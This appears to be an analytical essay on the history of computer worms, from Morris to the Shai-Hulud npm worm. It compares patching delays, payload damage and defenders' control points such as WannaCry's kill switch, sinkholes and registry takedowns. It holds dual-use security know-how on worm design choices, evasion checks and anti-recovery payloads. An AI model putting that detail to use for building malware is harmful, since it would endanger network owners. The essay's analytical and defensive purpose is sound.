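The Morris outbreak is the best example for Geer's side. Most of the internet's machines were safe because they differed from the ones the worm could run on, and Eichin and Rochlis included "Diversity is good" among their lessons. But the same worm shows how little protection a second platform provides, because Morris included a version of his program for each. Suns were immune to the finger attack, but many were infected through another route.

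Slammer suggested that running less popular software does not protect machines from worms, and a year later the Witty worm reached nearly all of an even smaller population of about 12,000 machines. A greater variety of software would have reduced the number of victims in each outbreak, but it would not have hidden any vulnerable group from the worms.

Slammer also harmed machines it did not infect. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston had patched all its servers in July 2002, but Panko reports that desktop computers with MSDE caught the worm and clogged the hospital's network. Running a different brand of database on the servers would not have prevented this, because all the machines shared the same network.

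WannaCry's exploit failed on Windows XP, often causing a crash, because of a difference in memory layout. This was an accidental version of what the Air Force workshop had recommended. It supports Schneier's view that a monoculture is less uniform than it looks, though another worm author might have tested the code on XP and made it work there.

NotPetya gives some support to both sides. The worm cascaded through machines that were alike in accepting the same administrators, which was the similarity that mattered. Maersk's mix of old and new Windows versions did not save it, and its oldest systems were a liability, as Schneier's argument would predict. The company's quick rebuild also suggests that a standard configuration is valuable when staff have to reinstall everything quickly.

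A company with identical computers can still contain a worm like NotPetya by giving each region its own administrator accounts and blocking most traffic between regions. Steinberg and colleagues judge that dividing the network would have significantly limited the damage at Maersk. Such barriers would provide much of the protection that Geer wanted from a mix of operating systems, at lower cost because staff could keep using just one. They would also leave one region's domain controllers intact if another region lost its own.

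### Patches that people had not installed

Slammer, WannaCry and NotPetya all used vulnerabilities for which Microsoft had already released patches. In Slammer's case, Microsoft published the patch on 24 July 2002, six months before the worm appeared, and labelled it critical. One administrator whom Panko quotes had installed it on all his company's servers within 72 hours.

Many others had reasons to delay installing the patch. It required a lot of manual work and would not install without an earlier package of updates. A cumulative patch in October undid the protection unless the administrator chose a particular option. An easier version arrived on 17 January 2003, eight days before the worm, when many companies were probably still testing it. Administrators had also learned to distrust patches. In December 2002 Microsoft released one for Windows NT that could crash the computer, and left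 it available until February. Microsoft also had trouble keeping up with its own patches, and Slammer hit the company hard.

WannaCry came 59 days after Microsoft's patch of 14 March 2017, and NotPetya came 105 days after it. Nearly all of the WannaCry victims that Kaspersky saw ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so they could have installed the patch before the outbreak. Owners of some older systems could not, because Microsoft issued patches for those systems only after EternalBlue had leaked, and it issued none for the oldest. Millions of computers were still unpatched when NotPetya appeared, even though WannaCry had been in the news for six weeks.

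These delays were normal. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022), a set of mathematical models of attack and defence, uses the empirical finding that for about half of all vulnerabilities, half of the patches are in place within about 100 days. It represents the share of machines with the patch after t days as

P(t) = 1 − e^(−βt)

with β = 1/144 per day. The share without the patch then halves every 100 days.

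More recent figures show faster patching. Verizon's 2024 annual report on data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the vulnerabilities on a US government list of those attackers were known to be using. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the list contains the most urgent cases, which organisations have most reason to fix quickly. The table applies both rates to the three outbreaks to show what typical patching would have left exposed. It does not show how many machines were actually vulnerable.

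| | Days from patch to outbreak | Still unpatched if half patch within 100 days | Still unpatched if half patch within 55 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL Slammer | 185 | 28% | 10% |
| WannaCry | 59 | 66% | 48% |
| NotPetya | 105 | 48% | 27% |

At the faster rate, almost half of the machines would still be unprotected against a worm released as soon after a patch as WannaCry was. The formula also underestimates how long the slowest owners take to patch. With a halving time of 55 days, it leaves 1 percent of machines unpatched after a year, whereas Verizon found about 8 percent of the vulnerabilities still open.

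Patching also protects patched machines much better than it protects unpatched ones. If owners had patched half of the 75,000 machines that Slammer infected, the worm would have found victims half as often, and its doubling time would have risen from 8.5 to 17 seconds. In the model, it would then have taken a little over four minutes to infect half of the remaining machines, instead of 140 seconds. Half as many machines would have been infected, but the worm would have reached the unpatched ones only about two minutes later.

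### The CrowdStrike failure

Administrators who delay updates are guarding against a real danger. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon software, which many large organisations use to detect attacks. The update made Windows computers crash, and many crashed again each time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. That is about 37 times as many as WannaCry infected, though no attacker or worm was involved. Macs and Linux computers did not crash.

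CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. This spared computers that had not yet received it, but many of the crashed ones could not stay running long enough to download a correction. Staff had to start them in a special mode and delete a file, often by hand, and on machines with encrypted disks they first had to find a recovery key. On 25 July, six days after the failure, CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, said more than 97 percent of the company's Windows installations were online again. That figure included machines that had never crashed, so the share of crashed machines back online was somewhat lower.

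The failure supports part of the case for uniform fleets, because one short set of instructions repaired machines all over the world. The update had erased no files, so the computers worked as before once staff had deleted the faulty file. But the failure shows a limit to that case, since a company can patch or rebuild identical computers quickly and remotely only while they still respond, and a shared fault can stop them all from responding at once.

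## What the payload did to infected machines

CrowdStrike's faulty update stopped about nine times as many computers as WannaCry and NotPetya combined had infected, but it did not damage the files on them. This suggests that lasting damage depends mainly on what a program does to each machine, and less on how fast or how far it spreads. The worms only partly support this claim, because total damage is the number of infected machines multiplied by the average damage to each. A destructive worm that infects few machines can therefore do less harm than a mild one that infects many.

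### Damage per machine

The Morris worm and Slammer had no payload and left infected machines overloaded but otherwise intact. After Slammer, many operators shut their machines down, disconnected them, installed the patch and restarted them with few, if any, ill effects, according to SpaceDaily's *Sapphire Slams A Worm Into .Earth* (2003).

WannaCry locked a machine's files but left the machine able to run. NotPetya did more damage. Halstead and Righetti explain that it ran with system-level privileges, which let it corrupt both the master boot record, which a Windows computer needs to start, and the master file table, an index of where each file is on the disk. The way a worm gets in affects how much its payload can destroy, because a program with only an ordinary user's permissions can encrypt that user's files but may not be able to reach the backups.

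The table also includes Witty, which attacked security software in 2004, and Conficker, which a Ukrainian criminal group created in 2008. Conficker gave the group control of about 10 million machines, but the group never used them for a major attack.

| | Machines infected | Payload | Condition of an infected machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris | Up to 6,000 | None | Overloaded, files intact |
| SQL Slammer | At least 75,000 | None | Flooding its network, files intact |
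| Witty | About 12,000 | Overwrote random parts of the disk | Working until it crashed, often for good |
| Conficker | About 10 million | Remote control, little used | Working, but open to its makers' commands |
| WannaCry | About 230,000 | Encrypted files | Running, files locked |
| NotPetya | About 670,000 (weak estimate) | Wiper | Unable to start |

Conficker is the best evidence for the importance of the payload. It infected about 15 times as many machines as NotPetya and destroyed nothing.

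Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused roughly $1 billion in damage and NotPetya roughly $10 billion. That is about $4,000 per infected machine for WannaCry and $15,000 for NotPetya. NotPetya infected about three times as many machines and did between three and four times as much damage per machine, so reach and damage per machine contributed about equally to the gap. These figures are rough, and the payload does not explain all of the difference per machine, because a company that loses its domain controllers also loses the use of computers that were never infected.

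### The list of 17 major worms

Johansmeyer's dataset, which underlies Halstead and Righetti's table of 17 worms, includes attacks that had a public damage claim of more than $800 million and affected a "significant" number of companies. The second requirement is loose. Johansmeyer told Halstead and Righetti that more than ten companies would plausibly be enough and more than 25 definitely would. Halstead and Righetti left out Stuxnet, a worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, because they could not find the source of its $2.9 billion figure and doubted that it met the threshold.

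The table lists four of the 17 worms as data-damaging: ILOVEYOU, SirCam, WannaCry and NotPetya. This count is uncertain. SirCam was supposed to delete files under certain conditions, but a bug apparently kept its payload from working. Klez, which the table lists as not damaging data, contained a time-delayed eraser.

The list includes 13 worms that did not damage data, which is some evidence against the payload claim. That evidence is weakened by the list's damage figures, many of which come from news sites and company blogs. Where sources disagreed, Johansmeyer took the higher number. The Melissa worm of 1999 is listed at more than $1 billion, but its author's plea agreement put the damage at "over $80M", which would have excluded it. For SoBig, an email worm of 2003, estimates at one congressional hearing ranged from $500 million to $30 billion, and the dataset has $65 billion. Halstead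 and Righetti would not be surprised if the figures from before 2005 were at least ten times too high.

Another problem is that the list includes only expensive worms, so it cannot show how often a worm without a payload causes little financial damage. It also omits destructive worms with few victims, including Witty.

### The Witty worm

Witty spread through BlackICE and RealSecure, firewall and monitoring products from Internet Security Systems (ISS). These products inspected incoming traffic for attacks, and their code for examining chat messages had a vulnerability. The security company eEye found it on 8 March 2004, and ISS released a corrected version the next day. Weaver and Ellis (2004) report in *Analyzing the Attacker* that the BlackICE release notes did not mention a security fix. eEye published its warning on 18 March, and the worm appeared the following evening. Customers therefore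 had about a day to install the update after learning that it was urgent, compared with 59 days before WannaCry.

*The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004) is the main account of the outbreak. Shannon and Moore monitored a block of unused addresses that made up 1/256 of the internet, and saw 110 infected machines in the first ten seconds and 160 after half a minute. A single copy could not have found so many victims that quickly by chance, so the attacker must have started with a list of targets or with machines already under control.

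Each copy sent itself to 20,000 random addresses, tried to overwrite a random 64-kilobyte section of a disk, and repeated both steps until the machine crashed or someone restarted it. The number of active machines levelled off after about 45 minutes, close to what the epidemic model predicts. At the peak, the average infected machine sent 970 copies a second, enough to reach one of the 12,000 vulnerable machines about every six minutes. At that rate, starting from 160 machines, the worm should have infected 90 percent of the vulnerable machines in about 40 minutes.

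Shannon and Moore estimated that at most 12,000 machines were infected. F-Secure, a security company, thought this too low, because many machines corrupted themselves before anyone could detect them and others were behind firewalls that hid their traffic. The first reason is weak, because a machine sent 20,000 copies before it first tried to write to a disk, and on average 78 of those would have gone to the block of addresses that Shannon and Moore were watching. The second reason is more plausible, so the true number may be higher.

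Witty could never generate about 10 percent of addresses because of a subtle mistake in how it built them at random, so it missed about 10 percent of its potential victims. Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005) showed this in *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*. Early commentators had thought that Witty reached every vulnerable machine, and Schneier (2004), in *The Witty Worm*, had called it bug-free.

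Half of the infected machines were inactive after 12 hours. Shannon and Moore attribute this mainly to the payload, although filtering and repairs also contributed. The payload could disable a machine without erasing much of its disk. Each time it tried to erase data, the worm chose one of eight disk numbers, and 52 of the 100 machines that Kumar and colleagues checked had only one disk, so most attempts on those machines failed. At the average sending rate over the outbreak, a machine with one disk would have lost 64 kilobytes about every seven and a half minutes, or about 6 megabytes in 12 hours. Such a machine failed when the worm happened to erase something Windows needed, and most of its data was probably still on the disk.

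### Does destroying a machine stop a worm from spreading?

A worm that destroys its host at once cannot use that host to infect others, which might seem to force the worm's author to choose between spreading widely and doing damage.

A small change to the epidemic model shows how strong this effect is. As before, let K be the rate at which one infected machine infects others at the start, and let δ be the rate at which infected machines fail. Early in the outbreak, the number of infected machines then grows at the rate

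K − δ

instead of K. The worm spreads only if K is larger than δ, which means that the average machine must infect more than one other before it fails.

For Witty, the growth rate K was about 0.16 per minute at peak sending speed. If half of the machines failed in 12 hours, the rate δ at which the payload disabled them was at most about 0.001 per minute. Destruction therefore slowed the worm's early growth by less than 1 percent. Weaver and Ellis reached the same conclusion from the code and wrote that the payload "does not significantly slow the worm's spread".

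The trade-off between spreading and destroying machines is even weaker for a faster worm. If Slammer had begun to destroy machines after ten minutes, it would still have infected almost as many, because few potential victims were left by then. Weaver told SpaceDaily that a slightly larger version could have erased hard drives.

A delayed payload removes the trade-off between damaging machines and spreading the worm, because every infected machine keeps spreading it until the damage begins. But the delay also gives defenders a chance to find and remove the worm. If the payload had waited for the worm to finish spreading, defenders would have had most of a day with Code Red and ten minutes with Slammer.

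A payload can also act only on a particular target. Stuxnet, which Halstead and Righetti attribute to the US and Israel, spread through ordinary Windows computers but did damage only where it found the industrial equipment it was built to sabotage. Owners of the other infected computers had little reason to notice it. An infected machine that still works normally is therefore weak evidence that a worm is harmless.

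### Harm from worms without payloads

Worms can do harm without a destructive payload. Slammer had no payload at all, yet it caused flight cancellations and disrupted emergency calls. Sasser, a 2004 worm, also had no destructive payload, but its traffic led many companies to shut down their systems. Colleen Shannon, who studied both Slammer and Witty, told SpaceDaily that Slammer's greatest harm was collateral, from database servers going out of service and networks overloading.

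The objection holds for disruption during an outbreak. Slammer's speed caused the congestion, and a slower worm with the same victims would have caused much less. But congestion ends when operators filter the traffic or disconnect the infected machines, whereas files remain encrypted or overwritten. Halstead and Righetti likewise expect recovery from worms that only create traffic to be quicker and easier. The exception is a service that people needed during the outbreak, such as emergency calls, because restarting a server the next day doesn't help people whose calls failed.

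A destructive worm can also do both kinds of harm at once. At its peak, Witty was damaging disks while sending more than 11 million packets a second, a fifth of Slammer's rate from less than a sixth as many machines. The payload claim therefore holds for damage that outlasts the outbreak, provided the worm reaches enough machines. Schneier thought Witty would have been the most damaging worm up to that time if it had used a common Windows vulnerability.

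### Why most authors chose mild payloads

Since destructive payloads did so little to hinder fast worms, the mild payloads of most worms need another explanation. Halstead and Righetti looked for the motives behind the 17 worms they listed. Four were clearly meant to make money, and two more may have been. Another four may have been attempts at broad destruction. Nobody knows the motive for five, including Slammer.

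Attackers who want money usually need the infected machines to keep working. SoBig's makers used them to send spam, and the group behind the Storm worm charged for attacks that flooded websites with traffic. Attackers also need to avoid too much attention. Conficker spread so widely that its makers apparently decided it was too risky to use. WannaCry's makers tried to make money through damage, but because of flaws in its code and payment system, their accounts received only about $250,000. North Korea took far more, $81 million, from Bangladesh's central bank in a targeted attack.

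States have to consider what a worm will do to their own side. NotPetya damaged companies in Russia, and Russia has not released a worm since. Halstead and Righetti suggest that fear of a backlash may be part of the reason, though they add that Russia may have lacked the exploits or preferred to use them for spying.

A wish to show off is a less reliable source of restraint. The authorities suspected that Sasser's author wanted to prove his skill, and his worm left files alone. ILOVEYOU's author apparently had the same motive, but his worm corrupted documents beyond repair.

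Witty's author is still unknown. Weaver and Ellis argue that someone who only wanted power over many machines would have installed a way to control them instead of ruining them. They suggest the target may have been ISS or one of its customers. Kumar and colleagues later found that 110 of the first infected machines were at a single US military site, and speculated that the attacker was an ISS insider who knew the company's customers. A 2005 mailing-list post, *analysis of the Witty worm*, called this allegation gratuitous. The evidence for it is weak, since people outside ISS could also have known what software the site used.

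Schneier expected other worm writers to reuse Witty's code. None of the 17 worms on the list damaged data between 2001 and 2017, but this was only partly due to attackers' restraint. Microsoft improved its patching and email filtering from 2003, and Halstead and Righetti conclude that low-skilled attackers could no longer launch major worms.

Attackers differ in how much they fear arrest, want profit and worry about retaliation. In a small survey in December 2025 and January 2026, Halstead and Righetti asked four security experts and 13 forecasters with strong records how likely it was that at least one attacker of each type would launch a data-damaging worm within a year if able to. For individual professional hackers, the median answer was 85 percent among the experts and 99 percent among the forecasters. For the most capable states, the medians were 35 and 5 percent. Estimates varied much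 more for teams of about ten, such as criminal groups. The experts said 60 percent and the forecasters 90 percent, while Halstead and Righetti's own estimate was 4 percent.

The figures for individuals can be high even if most hackers are not malicious, because there are so many hackers. The survey's respondents estimated that there were between 10,000 and 100,000 individual professionals. If 10,000 people could release a destructive worm, and each independently had a one in 10,000 chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one such worm that year would be 63 percent.

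## Stopping a worm from outside: the WannaCry kill switch and other control points

If thousands of people could release a destructive worm, defenders can't count on all of them holding back. They also need ways to stop a worm that is already spreading, and cleaning machines one at a time is usually too slow. Their best hope is a control point, a place from which one person or organisation can affect many copies of the worm at once. Slammer's code had no control point, since its copies sent out nothing except more copies, but WannaCry's code contained a kill switch that ended the outbreak.

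### 12 May 2017

The fullest account of that day is MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), which Marcus Hutchins published under his online name the next day. Hutchins worked for Kryptos Logic and was supposed to be on holiday. Infected machines began looking up the worm's web address at about 8 AM UTC. Hutchins noticed the outbreak five and a half hours later, at about 2:30 PM British time, when he came home from lunch and found reports of hospital systems failing across the country. He doubted that so many staff had opened the same malicious email, so he suspected that the program was spreading by itself.

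A fellow researcher helped Hutchins get a copy of WannaCry. When he ran it on a test machine, the worm tried to contact an unregistered address, so he registered it. The registration was "inexpensive", according to *An alert researcher, cooperation helped stem cyberattack* (2017).

This was routine work for Hutchins. Malware often receives commands through web addresses, and he looked for unregistered ones to point at a sinkhole, a server that defenders run to receive traffic from infected machines. He had registered several thousand over the previous year. A sinkhole lets researchers count infections, warn victims and occasionally take control of the malware.

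At first nobody understood what the registration had done. Seconds after the address went live, an analyst at Talos, Cisco's security research group, asked Hutchins for the program and then could not get it to do anything. Hutchins had no time to investigate because his sinkhole servers were close to overload. At 6:23 PM he asked a colleague to check whether the worm would move on to new addresses. The colleague reported that registering the address had set off the encryption, but Darien Huss of the security company Proofpoint had just posted the opposite conclusion.

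Hutchins confirmed that the address was a kill switch by running the worm twice. The worm did nothing when it could reach the address, but it encrypted his test files when he blocked the connection. If he registered the address about seven hours into the outbreak, he controlled the kill switch for roughly two and a half hours before he knew what it was.

The colleague was wrong but had good reason to worry. Registering an address that a worm contacts can change what the worm does on every infected machine that can reach that address, and Hutchins registered this one before anyone on his team had worked out what the check did.

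### Why the worm checked the address

Hutchins came to think that the worm checked the address in a badly designed attempt to avoid analysis. Researchers run suspicious programs in a sandbox, a sealed test environment, and some sandboxes answer every web request, even for addresses that don't exist. An answer from a nonsense address would therefore suggest that the worm was in a sandbox. Necurs, an earlier piece of malware, used a sounder version of this check, looking up five random addresses and quitting if all five led to the same place. WannaCry used a single fixed address, so once Hutchins registered it, every copy that could reach it got the answer it would have got in such a sandbox.

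The rival explanation is that the attackers wanted a way to stop the worm if they lost control of it. In *WannaCry Aftershock*, a 2019 study for the security company Sophos, Mackenzie considers the sandbox theory more likely. Grooten (2017) finds neither theory satisfactory in *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero*. He points out that researchers were known to register such addresses very quickly, and that there are much better ways to build an off switch or detect a sandbox.

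Grooten's objection is weaker if WannaCry's makers were careless. They botched their payment system, so a clumsy sandbox check fits the rest of their work. Grooten was writing just after Hutchins was arrested on suspicion of helping to create unrelated banking malware. The arrest had led some people to suggest that Hutchins planted the kill switch himself to look like a hero. Grooten, who knew him, dismissed the idea.

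### Whether someone was bound to find it

Grooten argues that sinkholing was so common that someone was always going to register WannaCry's kill-switch address, and that Hutchins was merely the first. He therefore disagrees with the common description of the worm's end as a stroke of luck, at least about Hutchins's part in it. Huss, analysing the worm independently in Michigan, spotted the check the same day.

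If Hutchins had not registered the address when he did, another researcher would probably have done so within hours. Even a few hours' delay would have mattered, because the worm was infecting more than 30,000 machines an hour on average and it was only late morning on the US East Coast.

Routine sinkholing explains why someone found the switch quickly, but stopping the worm this way also depended on the attackers' mistake in leaving a switch to find. A sinkhole usually lets researchers watch an outbreak, and Grooten calls it "somewhat unique" that a successful connection stopped this one.

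### How the switch could fail

The kill switch could not recover files that WannaCry had already encrypted, and it protected only machines that could reach Hutchins's server. If a firewall or proxy server blocked the connection, or the network had no link to the internet, the worm attacked as if the address were still unregistered. A security team that blocked the strange address, normally a sensible precaution, would have disabled the kill switch on its own network.

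The servers were also a weak point. They came close to their maximum load on the first afternoon, partly because traffic from a very large botnet (a group of infected machines under common control) that Hutchins had sinkholed the week before was using up bandwidth. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped make sure nobody mistook the sinkhole for the criminals' own equipment. If someone had shut it down by mistake or deliberately flooded it with traffic, the original worm could have started spreading again.

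Hutchins warned that the attackers could remove the check and try again. On 14 May, two days after the outbreak began, Kaspersky found a version without a working kill switch on VirusTotal, a site that checks suspicious files uploaded by users. The next day, Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reported a version that checked a different address. Check Point registered that address too, and was soon receiving a connection every second.

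Someone needed only two days to remove the feature that ended the outbreak. Mackenzie concludes that whoever made such changes edited the finished program instead of rebuilding it from source code, which suggests that the original authors were not involved.

The version found on 14 May could spread freely, but the archive that held its encryption program was corrupt, so it infected machines without encrypting their files.

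### WannaCry after 2017

That same broken file was still the most common version when Mackenzie studied attacks on Sophos's customers in the last three months of 2018. Sophos's software had blocked 5.1 million attempted infections, involving 12,481 different versions of the worm. The original appeared only 40 times. Mackenzie obtained 2,725 of the versions, which made up almost 98 percent of the attempts. All of them bypassed the kill switch and had a corrupt payload.

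It is unlikely that all these editors broke the payload independently, and many of the files probably descended from a few early ones. Broken versions were also more likely to survive. A version that encrypted files would have alerted its victims, who would have cleaned or replaced their machines, but a broken one could sit on an old computer unnoticed for years. The broken versions also gave some accidental protection, because WannaCry skips machines that already carry a copy, working or not.

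The original worm had not died out either. Jamie Hankins, who registered the address with Hutchins, said the kill switch prevented about 60 million encryptions in June 2019 alone. Mackenzie takes this to mean that potentially thousands of computers still carried the original worm, so most of the 60 million must have been repeats on the same machines. Sophos rarely saw the original, probably because a copy that reaches the server quits before it attacks other computers. Mackenzie concludes that only keeping the address running was preventing a second outbreak. Microsoft's patch alone would not have cleared these machines, because it blocked new infections but did not remove existing ones.

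In August 2018 a WannaCry variant interrupted production at TSMC, the Taiwanese chip maker. Staff had connected new equipment to the company's private network without first scanning it for malware. According to Liberty Times, the worm then spread through that network to other plants. Security Affairs reports that it infected more than 10,000 machines. Many crashed or kept restarting.

The infection began on the evening of 3 August. TSMC (2018) reported that by the afternoon of 5 August it had recovered about 80 percent of the affected tools, and that it expected to finish the next day. It said its data was intact and estimated the loss at about 3 percent of the quarter's revenue, although SecurityWeek gives 2 percent. In its annual report, TSMC conceded that its firewalls had not effectively stopped the spread. The kill switch did not stop the infection either, because this variant lacked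 it or because the factory machines could not reach the address.

### The slow clean-up of Conficker

Other worms have also persisted, as WannaCry did. Conficker, a 2008 worm that infected about 10 million machines, lasted for years after its makers lost control of it.

Machines infected with Conficker looked for orders every day at 250 new web addresses, which the worm generated by a formula. The attackers needed to register only one of these, so defenders had to register or block them all. Microsoft, antivirus companies, academic researchers and the organisations that manage web addresses worked together to do this. The Conficker Working Group (2010), as they became known, judged the effort "very successful" despite a few errors. But two of those errors, in March 2009, let the attackers update some of the machines, and in April the updated machines received a program that sold fake antivirus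 software, which close to a million people bought.

Controlling the addresses cut the attackers off but didn't stop the worm spreading, because each copy could infect the next machine without instructions. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used the sinkhole's records to follow the worm in 62 countries and found that infections peaked only around the end of 2010, more than two years after Microsoft's patch. After the peak, infections in the median country fell by 37 percent a year. At that rate, reaching 1 percent of the peak takes almost ten years. Nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the worm appeared.

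Several countries had national centres that warned the owners of infected machines through their internet providers and helped them clean up. Asghari and colleagues found no visible effect of these centres on how fast Conficker grew, how high it peaked or how quickly it declined. Only about seven of the countries they compared had such a centre, so the comparison could have missed a modest benefit, though a large one should have shown up.

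They suggest that some providers ignored Conficker because defenders had already neutralised it. Two North American providers that did warn their customers said that some customers ignored repeated notices and others were reinfected soon after cleaning their machines. In many countries Conficker declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, so people with infected computers were slower than average even to replace them.

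Leaving these machines alone was risky, because a machine that one attacker can no longer control may still be open to another. Asghari and colleagues compared the Conficker records with those for GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, and found that 15 percent of the GameoverZeus internet addresses appeared in both. Machines can change or share addresses, which distorts such comparisons, but matching the records day by day still gave an overlap of 6 percent.

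### The file that stopped NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, the day NotPetya struck, Amit Serper of the security company Cybereason found something that looked like another kill switch. When the program started, it searched the Windows folder for a file with its own name and quit if it found one. Anyone could protect a computer by creating an empty file with that name.

This protected only one machine at a time, so Colon calls it a vaccine and not a kill switch. Serper made the same point, and *Boston security researcher discovers 'vaccine' for Petya ransomware* (Becker's Hospital Review) quotes him calling it "a temporary workaround". Hutchins had protected machines all over the world by registering one address, but administrators facing NotPetya had to create the file on every computer before the worm reached it. The worm spread through some networks in seconds, and it had already hit some organisations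 by the time the vaccine was discovered.

NotPetya probably looked for the file to avoid running twice on the same machine. A worm author who drops this kind of check risks repeated infections, which can overload machines and expose the worm, as they did in 1988.

### Retadup

Defenders had more power over Retadup than over either of these, because they could use its own servers to remove it. It spread on USB drives through shortcuts that looked like the user's folders. Because a person had to click on one, Retadup was not strictly a worm. Its makers mostly used their victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency.

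Avast's *Putting an end to Retadup* describes a design flaw the antivirus company found in how infected machines communicated with their server. The flaw allowed whoever ran the server to make the worm delete itself without running new code on the victims' computers. Much of the server equipment was in France, so at the end of March 2019 Avast took its plan to the French National Gendarmerie, which needed a prosecutor's approval.

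Until approval came in July, Avast and the police had to work in secret because they feared that the worm's makers, if alerted, would send ransomware to hundreds of thousands of machines for a last profit. The Gendarmerie then replaced the criminals' server with its own. Several thousand infected machines contacted it in the first second and received the reply that made the worm delete itself. The FBI took down the servers in the United States, and the operation eventually removed more than 850,000 infections. Owners did not have to do anything, so the operation avoided the problem that had defeated the Conficker clean-up.

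The defenders could spend more than three months preparing only because Retadup was doing little damage in the meantime. WannaCry and NotPetya would have done their damage long before a prosecutor had reviewed the case.

The takedown was also incomplete. *Retadup Worm Resurfaces 7 Years After Takedown to Spread CoffeeLoader Malware* (The Hacker News, November 2026) reported Kaspersky's finding that someone, possibly the original author, had begun re-registering Retadup's old web addresses about two years earlier and was using them to install other criminals' malware. Kaspersky says it protected about 15,000 systems, most of them in Peru, Angola, Russia and Bolivia. That is less than 2 percent of the number cleaned in 2019, but the count includes only systems that Kaspersky could protect.

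Someone could register those addresses because defenders had either let them lapse or never held them. Keeping them can be a large and permanent job. Shadowserver's *Avalanche 1,2,3…* describes an operation against the Avalanche criminal network in which defenders had to deal with 832,000 addresses, then repeat the process a year later for 840,000.

### Shai-Hulud and the npm registry

The Shai-Hulud worm, which appeared in September 2025, spread through npm, a registry that GitHub owns and runs. Programmers use npm to download packages of ready-made JavaScript code. When a developer installed an infected package, a script ran automatically and searched the computer for passwords and access keys. If it found keys for publishing on npm, the worm could publish infected versions of the developer's own packages. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the worm infected at least 187 packages and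 posted the credentials it stole publicly on GitHub.

GitHub could act against all the packages at once because they were all in its registry. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* says the company learned of the attack on 14 September, removed more than 500 compromised packages and blocked uploads containing known traces of the worm. GitHub believes the worm could otherwise have caused "an endless stream of attacks".

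Deleting the packages did not clean computers that had already installed them or disable the stolen credentials. A stolen credential works until it expires or someone cancels it, and GitHub could not cancel credentials for other companies' services. NCSC New Zealand (2025) told organisations to replace all developer credentials immediately. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, mostly listed steps that each organisation had to take itself. The final part of the clean-up therefore depended on thousands of separate owners, as it had with Conficker.

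In a later wave in August 2026, a variant called ChainDrop infected more than 400 packages that together had two billion monthly installs, according to *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026). TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gives a much higher count for the same wave. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that a payload researchers had already documented appeared in four new releases in September. It is unclear how far credentials stolen in earlier waves made the later ones possible.

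The attackers also got around provenance, an optional signed record of where and how an npm package was built. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes ten malicious versions of one package, all with valid provenance. Such a record can show that a package came through its maintainer's usual publishing system, but that doesn't make the package safe if an attacker controls the system.

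Rebuilding a system during recovery could bring the worm back. IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026) reports on cases handled by the security firm Sygnia, in which companies had published infected packages and also used them internally, so reinstalling their own software could reinfect the rebuilt system.

*Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (Cross, 2026) describes an October 2026 variant that monitored the GitHub credentials it had stolen and deleted the user's home directory if someone cancelled them. Victims who followed the usual advice to cancel credentials before cleaning up would have lost their files. If this report is right, the attackers had studied how defenders recover and designed the worm to exploit that procedure.

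### Why each control point existed

| Control point | What defenders could do with it | Why it existed | Would a competent author leave it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry's web address | Stop copies that could reach it | Probably a clumsy sandbox check | No |
| NotPetya's file check | Protect one machine at a time | Probably to avoid running twice | Perhaps, in a form that is harder to fake |
| Conficker's daily addresses | Cut the attackers off from infected machines | The attackers wanted to send orders | Yes, with better protection |
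| Retadup's server | Remove the worm from infected machines | The makers needed it to run their mining, and its design had a flaw | The server yes, the flaw no |
| The npm registry | Delete infected packages and block new ones | Shai-Hulud spread through a service with an owner | Yes, while the worm spreads this way |

WannaCry's kill-switch address was the most powerful of these control points against a fast worm. It was also the least likely to appear again, because attackers could remove it without slowing the worm or reducing its reach.

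Command servers are a more dependable control point, because an attacker who wants to make money from infected machines needs a way to control them. A wiper can destroy data without further orders. Defenders are therefore more likely to find a server they can seize when the attacker wants the machines to keep working than when the attacker wants to destroy them.

Unlike the other control points, the registry did not depend on the worm's author. GitHub would have been able to delete packages even if Shai-Hulud had been better written, and it could prepare to do so before an outbreak. But this works only for worms that have to pass through such a service. Slammer spread directly from one machine to the next. No single organization controlled its path, so many separate network operators each had to set up their own filters.

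## How quickly worm code was understood

Network operators couldn't filter Slammer until somebody found out which port it used. Defenders learn such things by watching a worm's traffic and by reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its machine code. This took hours or days for the four worms.

A worm with fixed code is unusually easy to study because it leaves a working copy of itself on every machine it infects. The copies are alike, so one laboratory's analysis applies to every victim. A human intruder may leave only traces and can act differently at the next company.

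Identical code can behave differently on different machines. Suiche (2017), in *Petya.2017 is a wiper not a ransomware*, found that NotPetya erased the first ten sectors of a disk if Kaspersky's antivirus program was running. Someone who only ran the worm on a test machine without that program might have missed this. Analysts therefore usually read a worm's code as well as running it in isolation.

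The table gives the time from the first infection to each stage of the work.

| | Morris | SQL Slammer | WannaCry | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First infection | 5:02 PM Eastern, 2 November 1988 | About 05:30 UTC, 25 January 2003 | About 08:00 UTC, 12 May 2017 | 27 June 2017 |
| Captured sample | 20 hours (at MIT) | Under 2 hours | 5 to 7 hours | Same day |
| Working description | 9 hours for the mail attack, 26 for the finger attack | Under 7 hours | 9 to 10 hours | Same day for the spread, next day for the payload |
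| First countermeasure | 13 hours for mail, 29 for finger | Under 2 hours (block the port) | 7 hours (kill switch) | Same day (a file on each machine) |
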